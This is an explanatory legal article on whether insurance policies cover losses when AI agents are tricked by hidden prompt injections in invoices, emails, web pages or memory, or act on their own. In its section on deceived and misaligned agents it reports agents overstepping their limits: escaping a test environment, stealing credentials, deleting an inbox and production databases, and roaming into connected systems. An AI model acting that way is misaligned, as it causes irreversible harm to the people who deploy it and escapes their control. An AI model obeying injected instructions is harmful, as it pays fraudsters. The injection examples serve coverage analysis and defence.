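# Authorised and unauthorised acts in insurance law, and losses caused by AI agents

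## What the policies cover and what "authorised" can mean

Commercial insurance against computer crime pays a business for money or property that it loses through the fraudulent use of a computer. Insurers wrote it to cover an outsider who breaks into a company's system and moves money out. Much of the litigation since then has concerned employees who were entitled to use the bank portal and sent money to a fraudster after being deceived by an email. Whether such a payment counts as authorised often determines whether the insurer owes the whole loss, a small part of it or nothing.

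Whether an act was authorised is harder to decide when an AI agent carried it out. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending payments or changing files, with limited human review. It works with valid credentials from its owner. Text can deceive it, much as an email can deceive a clerk. It can also cause damage that no outsider planned and its owner didn't ask for.

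### How a claim is decided

An insurance policy is a contract, and deciding a claim means working through its parts. The insuring agreement sets out which losses the policy covers, and the definitions give the meaning of its terms. Exclusions remove some of the cover that the insuring agreement grants. Endorsements, also called riders, amend the standard form and prevail over it where they conflict. If the policy covers the loss, the amount paid depends on the limit (the most the insurer will pay), any sublimit (a lower cap on one kind of loss) and the retention (the part of the loss that the business bears itself).

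*Daniel Speights v. Chubb Limited* (2026), a case from the Court of Appeals of South Carolina, illustrates the method. In September 2019 a law firm's bookkeeper received an email in the name of Daniel Speights, an attorney there, asking her to wire $250,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. She wrote back to ask whether the payment was personal, and the reply said it was. She sent the money from Speights's own account and discovered two days later that a hacker had been writing the replies. The firm's policy excluded money, but the firm had bought an endorsement that added cover for theft of money, "meaning any act of stealing". Speights argued that the hacker's fraud was stealing, and that any conflict between the endorsement and the exclusions made the policy ambiguous.

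The endorsement carried over every exclusion in the property section, including a "voluntary parting" exclusion, which removed cover when someone voluntarily handed over property because of a trick. The court held that the policy would therefore cover cash taken in an office break-in, but not funds that a fraudster tricked an employee into handing over. A second endorsement, for forgery, did not apply either, because it covered forged promises of payment, such as cheques, and a fake invoice is a demand for payment. The opinion is unpublished and has no value as precedent. The insurer that won was Auto-Owners, although the case title names Chubb.

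The insured must first prove that the loss falls within the insuring agreement, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Lowenstein Sandler's *Courts Reinforce Limits on Insurers' Efforts to Avoid Coverage*, a note from a law firm that advises policyholders, describes a New Jersey appeal decided on this rule in July 2026. A driver claimed for a ruined engine, and the trial judge dismissed her case because she had no expert to explain the failure. The appeal court reversed because she had shown a sudden and accidental loss, and the insurer had to prove wear and tear.

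The burden of proof could matter more than usual for AI agents, because the reason for an agent's act may be hard to reconstruct. If a policy covers only transfers made without the insured's consent, the business has to prove that it did not consent. If the policy covers transfers in general but excludes authorised ones, the insurer has to prove that the transfer was authorised. If the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses. This lends some support to the advice in Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), another law firm's note, to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of the human approvals it received.

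Courts start from the plain and ordinary meaning of a policy's words. If a term remains open to more than one reasonable reading, they generally prefer the one that favours the insured, a rule called *contra proferentem* (against the drafter), and they read exclusions even more strictly. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, has set out the test for liability insurance. A draft in The ALI Adviser defines plain meaning as the single meaning that the language can reasonably bear when applied to the facts of the claim. Under the Institute's *Restatement of The Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a term that has no plain meaning is ambiguous. Open Casebook's *RLLI Section 4* reproduces the Institute's defence of the rule favouring the insured, which is that it spreads the risk of unavoidable ambiguity over all policyholders.

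The facts of the claim matter here because "instruction" or "unauthorised access" may have one obvious meaning when a clerk misreads an email and two plausible meanings when software does. An insured with an AI loss can therefore argue that wording courts have already called clear is ambiguous, though the argument might not succeed. *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, observes that insurers very often win disputes over allegedly ambiguous terms, and Speights's claim is another example.

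Courts also do not normally add an exclusion that the insurer left out. In a July 2026 case, insurers asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to rule that public policy barred cover for hotels whose alleged negligence had allowed sex trafficking. The court refused, Lowenstein Sandler reports, because the insurers could have written such an exclusion and had not. A court would probably also refuse to read an AI exclusion into a policy that does not mention AI. But that silence does not broaden the insuring agreement, and a business must first show that its loss falls within it.

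### The policies that might respond

A commercial crime policy pays for the insured's own direct losses from listed crimes. National Law Review's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* (2026) describes the standard form as containing several separate insuring agreements, including one for theft by employees and one for forged cheques and similar documents. Computer fraud cover pays for loss that results directly from someone fraudulently using or entering a computer to transfer money or property. Funds transfer fraud cover pays when fraudulent instructions lead a bank to move money out of the insured's account, often only if the insured did not know of the instructions or consent to them.

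The loss when an employee falls for a fake email doesn't fit well into any of these. The employee has not stolen anything, the computer may only have carried a message, and the bank received a real instruction from somebody entitled to give it. Courts disagree about whether such losses are covered. Insurers responded by selling social engineering cover, an add-on for payments that an employee makes in good faith, relying on a fraudulent message. Its sublimits are commonly between $25,000 and $250,000, and some versions pay only if staff first checked the request, for instance by ringing a number they already had.

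Banks and some other financial businesses buy a financial institution bond, which gives similar cover with its own riders. Carlton Fields' *Seventh Circuit Finds That Fraudulent, Hacker-Directed Employee Transfers Not Covered Under Policy* summarises a 2026 case in which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit applied one. Hackers took over the email account of a non-profit corporation's chief financial officer and directed staff to send out more than $7 million. The corporation recovered $3 million and claimed the rest. One rider in its bond covered fraudulent entry or alteration of data in its computer systems. Another covered email fraud, but only where the message appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for a customer, and it excluded all other losses from relying in good faith on a fraudulent instruction emailed to the corporation. The corporation argued that an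 email from its own officer's account was sent within the company, not to it. The court held that only the recipient mattered and that the exclusion barred the claim.

The corporation had a second policy, with a computer fraud provision. The trial court had found that disputed facts prevented any ruling on that policy, according to Simpson Thacher's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses Arising Out Of Cyber-Crime* (2025). Cover for the same theft was refused under one wording and left undecided under another, which is a reason to distrust general statements that insurance does or does not cover a given kind of fraud.

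Cyber insurance covers losses from security incidents, such as ransom demands, income lost while systems are down, forensic work and legal costs. Payment usually depends on a defined event such as a "security failure" or "unauthorized access". *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (DeField, Weeks and Moore, 2026) explains that many standard cyber policies exclude fraudulent transfers because their insurers expect the crime policy to cover them. Where a cyber policy does include them, the cover can be nearly worthless. The paper gives the example of a $100,000 sublimit beneath a $1 million retention, which means the business must absorb $1 million of covered loss before the insurer pays anything.

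Professional liability insurance, including technology errors and omissions insurance, pays when a client claims that the insured's work or product caused the client a loss. Some brokers now adapt it to AI. *Who covers AI business blunders?* (The Star, 2026) reports that Founder Shield writes AI malfunction into professional services policies and, for an extra price, will extend cover to mistakes such as an AI ordering too much stock. Without such an extension, the policy would not pay a company whose agent empties the company's own account, because no client has made a claim.

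Commercial general liability insurance also covers claims by other people. Its Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that general liability, professional and cyber policies covered AI losses for years because nothing in their wording excluded them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Some insurers are now adding AI exclusions.

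One event can involve several of these policies. In *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects disputes over which policy applies, and lists among the unsettled points whether an AI system's output counts as an "instruction".

### Agents that fall for a trick and agents that go wrong alone

For insurance, the authority a business gives an AI system matters more than the technology. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) separates information risk from action risk. A chatbot that recommends a payment creates information risk, because a person still decides, while a system that executes the payment creates action risk, because it can cause an insured loss by itself. Tools that prepare an action and wait for approval fall between the two. The same model can be used in any of these ways, depending on what the business that deploys it allows it to do.

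In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. This works because a language model receives its owner's orders and the document it is processing as the same kind of text and cannot reliably distinguish the two. For example, an invoice might contain new bank details and an order to pay at once, written in white type on a white background. The agent reads this text even though a person looking at the invoice would not see it. The attacker does not need a password or a network breach.

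A deceived agent is an AI agent that causes a loss because an outsider fed it false or malicious content, such as hidden commands or a forged invoice that could also fool a person. A misaligned agent causes a loss by acting against its deployer's wishes without an outsider deceiving it. It need not be malicious or have a technical fault. In 2026, an OpenAI agent told to test its own hacking skills escaped its test environment, stole login credentials and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *When AI goes off-script*, an account of the incident by the British law firm Browne Jacobson, attributes this to the agent's search for the most efficient route to its objective, not to a malfunction.

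### Three meanings of "authorised"

In coverage disputes, "authorised" can refer to three separate ideas. Authorised access means the actor is allowed to enter and use the system. An authorised act is one that the principal, meaning the person or company the actor works for, instructed or permitted. Informed consent means the principal agreed to the act knowing the true facts.

Suppose a finance director gives a clerk a login for the company's bank portal and tells the clerk to pay a builder's invoice for $40,000, but the invoice is forged. The clerk's access is authorised, and so is the payment, because the director ordered it. But the director has not given informed consent, because the director thinks a real builder will get the money. If the clerk instead uses the login to send $40,000 to a cousin, the access is still authorised but the payment is not. In a third case, the invoice is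 genuine and the director wants it paid, but the clerk's login has expired and the clerk borrows a colleague's password against company rules. The director permits the payment and knows the facts, so only the access is unauthorised.

Policies use different senses of "authorised". A cyber policy that requires "unauthorized access" depends on whether someone entered the system without permission. Simpson Thacher's *New York Court of Appeals Limits Scope of Cyber Coverage to Hacking* (2015) reports that New York's highest court limited a computer fraud rider in the same way that year, so that it covered losses from unauthorised access but not from false information entered by authorised users. Funds transfer fraud cover often depends on whether the insured knew of and consented to the transfer. A voluntary parting exclusion applies even if the insured's consent was obtained by fraud and so was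 not informed. An insurer may therefore be right to call a payment authorised in one sense while the business is right to call it unauthorised in another, and the result depends on which sense the clause uses.

An agent's act is more likely than a clerk's to be authorised in one sense but not in another. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* mentions an agent called OpenClaw that deleted the inbox of its user, Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The agent could evidently get into the inbox, but whether the deletion was authorised depends on what Yue had told it. Access can also change during a task. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to fix security holes. The agent then exploits one of the holes, moves through connected systems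 and exposes sensitive data. The company has let the agent into its network, but it is much less clear that this permission covers every system the agent then enters.

### Three standard claims

Three invented claims, each for $600,000, allow a like-for-like comparison.

In claim A, a false invoice tricks an employee into paying a fraudster. Losses like this are routine. *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes one that the cyber insurer Coalition handled in 2026, in which an employee sent $190,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with a deepfake of a chief executive. The same year, a recreational vehicle dealer lost an appeal in the Fifth Circuit after paying someone who posed as its building contractor. Its crime policy did not cover the entire loss (Bloomberg Law, *Hartford Insurer Beats RV Company's Appeal Over Transfer Fraud*, 2026).

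In claim B, the deceived agent case, an AI agent that handles supplier payments makes the same payment because of text hidden in the invoice.

In claim C, an agent with valid credentials causes the loss and no outsider is involved. The agent might pay suppliers twice, or destroy data that costs $600,000 to rebuild. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* notes that the incident involved an access token with too many permissions, but no attacker.

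| Claim | Authorised access | Authorised act | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tricked employee | Yes | Usually yes, if the employee had power to approve payments | No |
| B: deceived agent | Yes | Open: the agent had power to pay, but followed an attacker's text | No |
| C: misaligned agent | Yes, at least at the start | No, unless its permissions were wide enough to include the act | No |

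Most of the difficulty is in the middle column. A company acts through its employees, so an employee's mistaken decision to pay is normally the company's decision. Nobody has settled whether an AI agent's decision is also the company's, or whether the agent is merely a computer that a fraudster used.

The insured in all three claims has computer fraud cover of $1 million with a $25,000 retention, and social engineering cover with a cap of $100,000. If the $600,000 loss counts as computer fraud, the insurer pays $575,000. If it counts only as social engineering, the insurer pays $100,000 (assuming that any retention comes off the loss and not off the cap) and the business bears $500,000. If it is neither, the business bears the whole loss unless another policy pays. In claims A and B, the same sum goes to the same fraudster, and the insurer pays $475,000 more under the computer fraud cover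 than under the social engineering cover. Claim C has no fraudster, so crime insurance may be the wrong type of cover for it.

### No ruling yet on an agent's loss

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an insurance claim for a loss caused by a deceived or misaligned AI agent. Lyons treats disputes over AI wording as still to come, and Browne Jacobson calls it "far from clear" whether an agent's autonomous activity triggers cyber cover. Insurers may already have paid or refused such claims in private, since a settled claim produces no judgment.

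The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that in July 2024 a California district court let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, and treated its screening system as an agent of the employers who used it. That decision concerns who is liable to a rejected job applicant, whereas what an insurer must pay for depends on the wording of the policy.

For now, any answer has to be drawn by analogy from the nearest decisions, which involve hackers who gained access, authorised users who submitted false data, employees who were tricked and employees who abused their own access. A court may well accept the analogy for one clause and reject it for another. For example, it could treat an agent's payment as the company's own voluntary act but still hold that software is not an "employee" who can be deceived.

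## Breaking in versus sending false content

Some computer fraud clauses cover a loss only if the fraudster broke into the insured's system. Suppose a company runs an online portal where suppliers upload invoices. A thief who steals an administrator's password and adds a $40,000 payment to the queue makes a fraudulent entry into the system. A real supplier who logs in with its own account and bills $40,000 for work it never did sends false content through a permitted channel. The company loses the same sum in both cases, but under these clauses the insurer pays only for the loss the thief caused.

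AI agents make it harder to distinguish breaking in from sending false content, because an agent can treat text in an invoice as an instruction. The closest guidance comes from two disputes under New York law in which similar wording led to opposite results.

### False claims from permitted users

Universal American, a health insurer, sold private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme. Doctors and clinics submitted claims directly to its billing computer, which approved and paid the great majority without manual review. In late 2008, a few months after buying a financial institution bond from the insurer National Union, Universal lost more than $18 million to claims for treatment nobody had provided. A rider to the bond covered computer systems fraud up to $10 million, with a $250,000 deductible for each loss. Universal claimed about $7.8 million after deductibles,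 and National Union refused to pay.

The rider covered loss resulting directly from a fraudulent "entry of Electronic Data or Computer Program into" Universal's computer system, or from a fraudulent change of data or programs within it, if the entry or change caused money to be paid out. Universal read "entry" as input, so that a false claim was a fraudulent entry. National Union read it as gaining access to the system.

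New York's highest court sided with National Union in *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2015), mainly on grammatical grounds. "Fraudulent" stands before "entry" and "change", so it describes the act of entering or changing data, not the data itself. One dictionary meaning of "entry" is the right to enter, or access. A fraudulent entry is therefore dishonest access, which both parties agreed meant hacking. The court reasoned that the parties could have written "loss resulting directly from fraudulent data" if they had wanted to cover false claims.

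The court also relied on the rider's headings, which referred to computer systems, and on an exclusion for losses from fraudulent documents that someone used to prepare electronic data or typed into a terminal. It thought this exclusion would make no sense if the rider covered false content. That second argument is weak because an exclusion normally removes something the insuring agreement would otherwise cover.

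United Policyholders (2014), a non-profit that supports insured people and businesses, had also filed a brief. It pointed out that the rider counted an entry as fraudulent if an employee made it in good faith on a software contractor's instructions, although such an employee would not be a hacker. It also objected that one cannot "access" data "into" a computer. The court did not discuss the employee clause. It held that the rider was unambiguous, so Universal could not benefit from the rule that ambiguous wording is read in favour of the insured.

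The New York Court of Appeals' transcript of the oral argument (2015) helps to explain the result. Judge Pigott asked why a false bill should count as computer fraud if it came in electronically but not if it came by post. National Union's lawyer said that cover for Medicare fraud would have cost far more than the $170,500 Universal paid for a year. The judges evidently did not want a computer fraud rider to cover every fraud that passes through a computer. A court could have the same worry about AI agents, because if a business pays all its invoices through an agent, nearly all its invoice fraud will pass through the agent too.

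National Union's lawyer agreed that the rider would cover a "phony doctor" who entered the system without permission and caused a payment, a concession that could help a business that uses an AI agent. But according to the trial court's opinion, *Universal Am. Corp. v National Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (2013), some of the false claims used provider numbers for doctors who did not exist, or numbers stolen from real ones. The highest court still treated the whole loss as the work of authorised users, so it is unclear whether the rider would cover an impostor.

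### A forged sender's name

In September 2014 an accounts payable employee at Medidata, which provides online services for clinical trials, received an email that appeared to come from the company's president, telling her to help a lawyer with a confidential acquisition. The supposed lawyer telephoned, more emails followed, and three employees entered and approved a transfer of $4,770,226 to a thief.

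The emails were "spoofed", meaning they showed a false sender. An email has two sender addresses, like a letter with one return address on the envelope and another on the page. The thief's code put his own address on the envelope and the president's on the page. Gmail, which Medidata used for its company mail, showed recipients only the president's address, matched it to a list of contacts, and added the president's name and photograph.

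Medidata's crime policy covered transfers that resulted from a fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system, or a fraudulent "change to Data elements or program logic". "Data" meant any representation of information, and the policy also covered systems that Medidata used but didn't own. Its insurer, Federal, argued that the entry of the emails was authorised because Medidata's inbox was open to mail from anyone. It also argued that the thief had changed nothing, because Gmail had displayed the name and photograph in the normal way.

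The trial judge rejected both arguments in *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co* (2017), a decision of the federal court for the Southern District of New York. He wrote that hacking is only one of many methods a thief can use. He read Universal American's case as distinguishing fraud by unauthorised access from false data submitted by authorised users, and he treated emails containing code that masked the sender as unauthorised access. He contrasted them with the emails in *Taylor & Lieberman*, where the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had held that merely sending emails to an accounting firm was not unauthorised entry into its computers.

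The federal appeals court for New York agreed in the Second Circuit's *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), and left in place an award of $5.8 million including interest. It held that the thief had entered data by introducing the spoofing code into the email system, and had changed a data element because the code altered how the messages appeared. It distinguished Universal American's loss on the ground that computers were incidental to it. The company merely happened to process claims by computer and could have processed them on paper, whereas the spoofing compromised Medidata's email system itself. (The court also found that the loss was direct, which is a separate requirement.)

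The two cases are more alike than this suggests. Gmail and Universal's billing computer both worked as designed, and in each case false data led the software to produce a result the fraudster wanted. Perhaps the best explanation for the different outcomes is that the false claims concerned medical treatment, which the billing computer could not check, while the spoofed emails falsified the sender's identity, which an email system is supposed to display correctly. On that view, computer fraud cover applies when the fraud corrupts something the system itself is supposed to get right.

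The Second Circuit's decision is also a summary order, so lawyers may cite it and other judges may find it persuasive, but it isn't binding precedent. New York's lower courts must follow the state's highest court on the policy wording in Universal American.

### Claim B as false content

In claim B, hidden text in an invoice leads an agent to pay a fraudster. An insurer can argue in three steps that the claim falls outside computer fraud cover.

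The insurer would first argue that whoever sent this invoice had permission to do so, because the company invites invoices and gives its agent the job of reading them. It would then argue that the fraudster did not tamper with the system, since the agent is the same software after the payment as before. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, assumes an attacker of this kind, who can only influence what the agent reads and cannot modify the agent, its standing instructions or its tools. Finally, the insurer would apply the New York ruling that dishonest content from an authorised user is not a fraudulent entry. The comparison is close, because Universal's computer also paid most claims with no person involved.

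AI developers have described prompt injection in terms that help the insurer. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a type of social engineering attack, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Its example is an email that looks like routine follow-up to a meeting and claims that the reader's AI assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and submit the details elsewhere. The attack worked half the time in testing. The same lie might deceive a clerk, and insurers sell social engineering cover for losses caused that way. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading.

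The insurer can also cite *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a search box, and the database runs them. David C advises against treating prompt injection as this kind of code injection and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act for them. On this view, the fraudster in claim B would have misled the company's representative rather than broken in.

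The step about permission is the weakest of the three. A supplier has permission to submit an invoice, but not to direct the agent. The trial court in Universal American's case stressed that the doctors had used the system as intended, to submit claims, and a person who hides orders in white text on an invoice is not using the invoice channel as intended. It is also odd to call a bare command false. Universal's own lawyer told the judges that fraud concerns a material misstatement of fact. "Pay this today and skip the approval step" doesn't state a fact, although the new bank details next to it are false in the ordinary sense.

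The insurer's case is much stronger if the invoice contains no hidden commands and is a forgery that would also have fooled a person. The fraud then consists entirely of false information, as it did in the doctors' claims.

### Claim B as code

The business would answer that Universal American's rider covered the entry of programs as well as data. The trial court quoted the rider's definition of a program, which began with "related electronic instructions which direct the operations and functions of a computer". *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on leaks through agents' tools, explains that an injected instruction can influence which tool an agent selects and what values it supplies. For a payment agent, the tool could be a bank transfer and the values an account number and an amount. Text with that effect fits the definition's opening words fairly well.

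Next, the business would argue that permission to deliver a message does not include permission to run a program. Anyone may email a company, and a virus can arrive that way. The New York Supreme Court, which is the state's trial court, gave a computer virus as an example of "unauthorized data" that the rider covered. If coverage depended only on how the data was delivered, a virus sent to an open inbox would never qualify. Finally, the business would cite the Medidata decisions, in which the courts found a fraudulent entry of data although nobody had hacked anything.

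Security records and research often use the language of intrusion. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's entry in a public register of software flaws, describes a weakness in the company's Copilot assistant as "command injection" that lets an "unauthorized attacker" obtain information. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) proposes the word "promptware" for malware that begins with a prompt. A court would probably give these labels limited weight, because New York judges ask what an average insured would expect from the policy's words. Engineers also use "unauthorized" loosely. *AgentVisor* applies it to the tool call that the attacker wants, while assuming that the attacker cannot touch the agent.

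The insurer can reply that the wording of the definition also required a program's instructions to enable the computer to receive, process, store or send data. The agent could do all of that before the invoice arrived, and the hidden text only influenced what it did.

A more serious objection is that the model cannot separate instructions from data. As David C explains, it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. If a hidden command counts as a program because it influences what the agent does next, then so do the amount due and the payee's name. Every forged invoice would become computer fraud once an agent read it, which is the kind of expansion the New York judges resisted.

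The business can answer this objection by pointing to what it allowed the agent to do, without any theory of what happens inside the model. It wanted the agent to take the payee, the amount and the due date from an invoice, but not to follow instructions contained in it. A court could test that against the agent's written instructions and permission settings. This argument from permission looks better than the claim that text is literally code, and it targets the weakest step in the insurer's case.

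Wording that requires a change to "program logic" is harder to satisfy, because neither the agent's code nor the model has changed. A change to data is easier to show if the hidden text led the agent to overwrite the supplier's saved bank details, because that alters a stored record. In Medidata's case, an altered display was enough to count as a change to data.

Under Universal American's wording, an insurer should usually win if an AI agent pays on a plain forgery. If the agent pays because of hidden commands, the two sides' chances are close to even. Arguing that the wording is ambiguous may not help the business, since both courts found the wording before them unambiguous, one in the insurer's favour and the other in the insured's.

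### How the text reached the agent

How the invoice gets in matters because both courts cared about who had permission to do what. If a real supplier uploads it through its own account, only the hidden text distinguishes the case from the doctors' false claims. If a fraudster uploads the same file with the supplier's stolen password, the business has the simpler argument that the fraudster is like the phony doctor in National Union's concession, and it may not need to argue about prompt injection.

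An unsolicited email involves no stolen account. Federal's argument about the open inbox did not persuade the judges in Medidata's case, but they relied heavily on the code that disguised the sender. An attacker who hides a command in an email sent from a real address has not disguised the sender, and *Taylor & Lieberman* suggests that sending an email is not by itself an entry. The business would have to show that the hidden command manipulated its system as the spoofing code manipulated Medidata's.

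An attack through a public web page is the hardest case for the insured. Fortune (2025) describes how hidden commands on a page could lead an agent to share its user's emails or drain a bank account. The attacker sends the company nothing, and the company's own agent fetches the page, so it is difficult to say that the attacker entered the system. Medidata's policy also covered only violations "directed against" the insured organisation, and a page aimed at any agent that visits it might not meet that requirement. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) nonetheless describes an attacker who only hosts such a page as gaining "unauthorized access" to the user's system. That phrase makes sense to an engineer concerned with what the attacker ended up able to do, but coverage under an insurance clause may depend on how the attacker got in.

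The insured is in a better position if the hidden text is stored in the agent's memory. Some agents save notes from one task for use in later ones, and hidden text that ends up in those notes can cause a payment weeks later. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats this kind of persistence as a separate stage of an attack. The saved text changes the company's stored data, which suits a clause covering a fraudulent change of data within the system. Being stored also helps the insured meet Universal American's definition of electronic data, which was limited to information stored on disks or similar media. Text that the agent reads once from a web page might not meet that definition.

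An insurer could object that the agent itself wrote the note and was permitted to. Universal's lawyer answered a similar point by arguing that nothing in the rider required the fraudster to enter the data personally. The clause about employees acting in good faith supports this argument because it shows that an innocent person's entry could still be fraudulent.

### Wordings that favour one side

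National Union had sold broader wording to another customer. United Policyholders pointed out that National Union's policy in *Retail Ventures*, a 2012 case, covered fraudulent access to a computer system and, separately, "the insertion of fraudulent data or instructions" into one. A forged invoice is arguably fraudulent data, and a hidden command is very naturally read as a fraudulent instruction. A business with this clause could win claim B without showing a break-in.

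Another broad version covers the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer. In *Owens*, a Connecticut court found this wording ambiguous about how much computer use it required, though the judgment was later vacated by agreement between the parties. The New York Court of Appeals thought the clause was far broader than Universal's and so of little help to Universal. The broader wording would suit claim B well, because a computer both reads the invoice and makes the payment.

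Exclusions can undo this. The trial court in Universal's case discussed a New Jersey dispute in which Morgan Stanley's policy excluded losses from electronic data that a customer or other authorised person entered at an authorised terminal, whether or not the entry was fraudulent. An insurer could apply similar wording to a supplier who uses its own portal account. Universal's rider had the exclusion for fraudulent source documents, and an agent that turns an invoice into a payment order is arguably preparing electronic data from a source document. Universal's lawyer said the rider's exclusions dealt with negotiable instruments and securities. On that reading they would not apply to an ordinary invoice, but another policy could exclude more kinds of document.

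| Wording | Plain forged invoice | Invoice with hidden commands |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent entry of data or programs (Universal American) | Favours the insurer if the sender had permission | Close to even |
| Fraudulent entry of data, or change to data elements or program logic (Medidata) | Favours the insurer unless something disguises the sender | Leans towards the insured |
| Insertion of fraudulent data or instructions (*Retail Ventures*) | Favours the insured | Strongly favours the insured |
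| Use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer (*Owens*) | Leans towards the insured | Favours the insured |
| Exclusion for data entered by an authorised person (Morgan Stanley) | Favours the insurer if the sender had an account | Favours the insurer, unless permission did not extend to commands |

These are estimates, since no court has applied any of the clauses to an agent.

The phrase "unauthorized access" in cyber policies raises the same problem. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared AI threats with what insurers publicly say they cover. As an example of a grey area, they leave open whether prompt injection of a company's language model is "unauthorized access to a Computer System". A discussion published by Lowenstein Sandler raises a similar doubt, because the loss "wouldn't result from a typical hacking situation".

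Leung and colleagues think most of these claims are more likely to stay with cyber insurers for now than to move to AI-specific policies, some of which treat an attack as a failure of the model or agent. They reason that cyber cover has absorbed new kinds of attack before, and that many AI incidents also involve stolen credentials or data. The second reason doesn't apply to claim B, where the fraudster took only money and needed no password.

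A company whose agent leaks customer records is in a stronger position, because Morgan Lewis notes that cyber insurance may still apply when an autonomous system causes a recognised event such as a data breach. If the agent only pays a false invoice, and the policy covers the payment only if it followed unauthorised access, the company must again argue that the sender's permission to send an invoice did not include permission to give the agent instructions.

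## Direct loss and the person or machine in between

A business that proves fraudulent use of a computer can still lose its claim, because computer fraud clauses usually pay only for loss "resulting directly from" that use. In claim A, an employee reads the forged invoice, believes it, enters the payment on the bank's website and perhaps asks a colleague to approve it. If a court decides that one of those acts broke the link between the fraud and the loss, the insurer owes nothing under the computer fraud cover. In claim B, software handles every step, so the business could argue that its loss is more direct because no person stood between the fraudster and the money. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what "directly" means and which event a court treats as the start of the chain.

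### Immediate cause and proximate cause

American courts have read "directly" in two ways. On the strict reading, a loss results directly from a fraud only if it follows immediately, with nothing in between. The looser reading equates "directly" with proximate cause, the law's ordinary limit on responsibility for an act's consequences. A proximate cause need not be the last event before the loss. Under Georgia law, for example, an act is a proximate cause of its natural and probable consequences. A later event breaks the link only if it is independent of the act and the wrongdoer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

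Suppose a thief emails a clerk a false invoice for $40,000 and the clerk pays it the next day. On the strict reading, an insurer can argue that the loss resulted directly from the clerk's payment and only indirectly from the email. On the looser reading, the email is still the direct cause, because the thief intended the clerk to pay. If the clerk instead drove to the bank to query the invoice, and someone stole the company's cash from the car on the way, the email would not be the direct cause of that theft on either reading.

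Courts are split in the same way over insurance against dishonest employees, where some say that "direct means direct". Much of the litigation over computer fraud has been about which of these readings should apply there too.

### Tricked employees

The leading decision for insurers is the Fifth Circuit's *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016). In March 2013 a caller who claimed to represent Petrofac, a supplier to the oil company Apache, asked an Apache employee in Scotland to change the bank account for Petrofac's payments. The employee said the request had to be on Petrofac's letterhead. A week later an email arrived from a petrofacltd.com address (Petrofac's real domain was petrofac.com), with a signed letter attached. One employee rang the number on the letterhead to check, another approved the change, and Apache sent the criminals about $7 million that it owed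 to Petrofac. Apache recovered much of the money and put its remaining loss at about $2.4 million, before a $1 million deductible.

Apache's policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The trial judge thought the email was a substantial factor in the loss and that the later phone call and approval did not change that. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, reversed and called the email "merely incidental" to a transfer that Apache had authorised. The court reasoned that Apache had asked for the letter, had checked it badly, and had paid because it received genuine invoices, not because of the email.

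That last step is not convincing. Apache paid somebody because of the invoices, but the change of account sent the money to criminals and turned an ordinary payment into a loss.

A very similar fraud led to the opposite result in Michigan. American Tooling Center makes dies for the car industry and subcontracts some of the work to a Chinese company, YiFeng. In 2015 someone intercepted an email in which American Tooling's treasurer, Gary Gizinski, asked YiFeng for outstanding invoices, then posed as YiFeng and supplied new bank details. American Tooling sent about $834,000 to the wrong accounts. Before each payment, its staff checked that YiFeng had reached the right stage of production. Gizinski chose which bills to pay that week and typed in the details, and the assistant comptroller approved the transfer. But the company had no procedure for verifying a change of bank account.

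The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *American Tooling Center Opinion* (2017) treated those steps as intervening events that ruled out a direct loss. In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, Judge Moore (2018), writing for the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court, reversed that ruling. She reasoned that the emails had induced everything the staff did and that the company lost the money as soon as the transfer went through. She did not have to choose between the two readings of "direct" because she thought the loss satisfied both.

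Travelers, the insurer, also argued that American Tooling lost nothing by paying the impostor, because it owed YiFeng the same sum anyway. Moore answered with an analogy in which Alex owes Blair five dollars, and Casey snatches the bill as Alex holds it out. Casey has plainly caused Alex a direct loss, even though Alex owed Blair the money. The analogy also undermines the reasoning about genuine invoices in Apache's case, although Moore doesn't discuss that decision.

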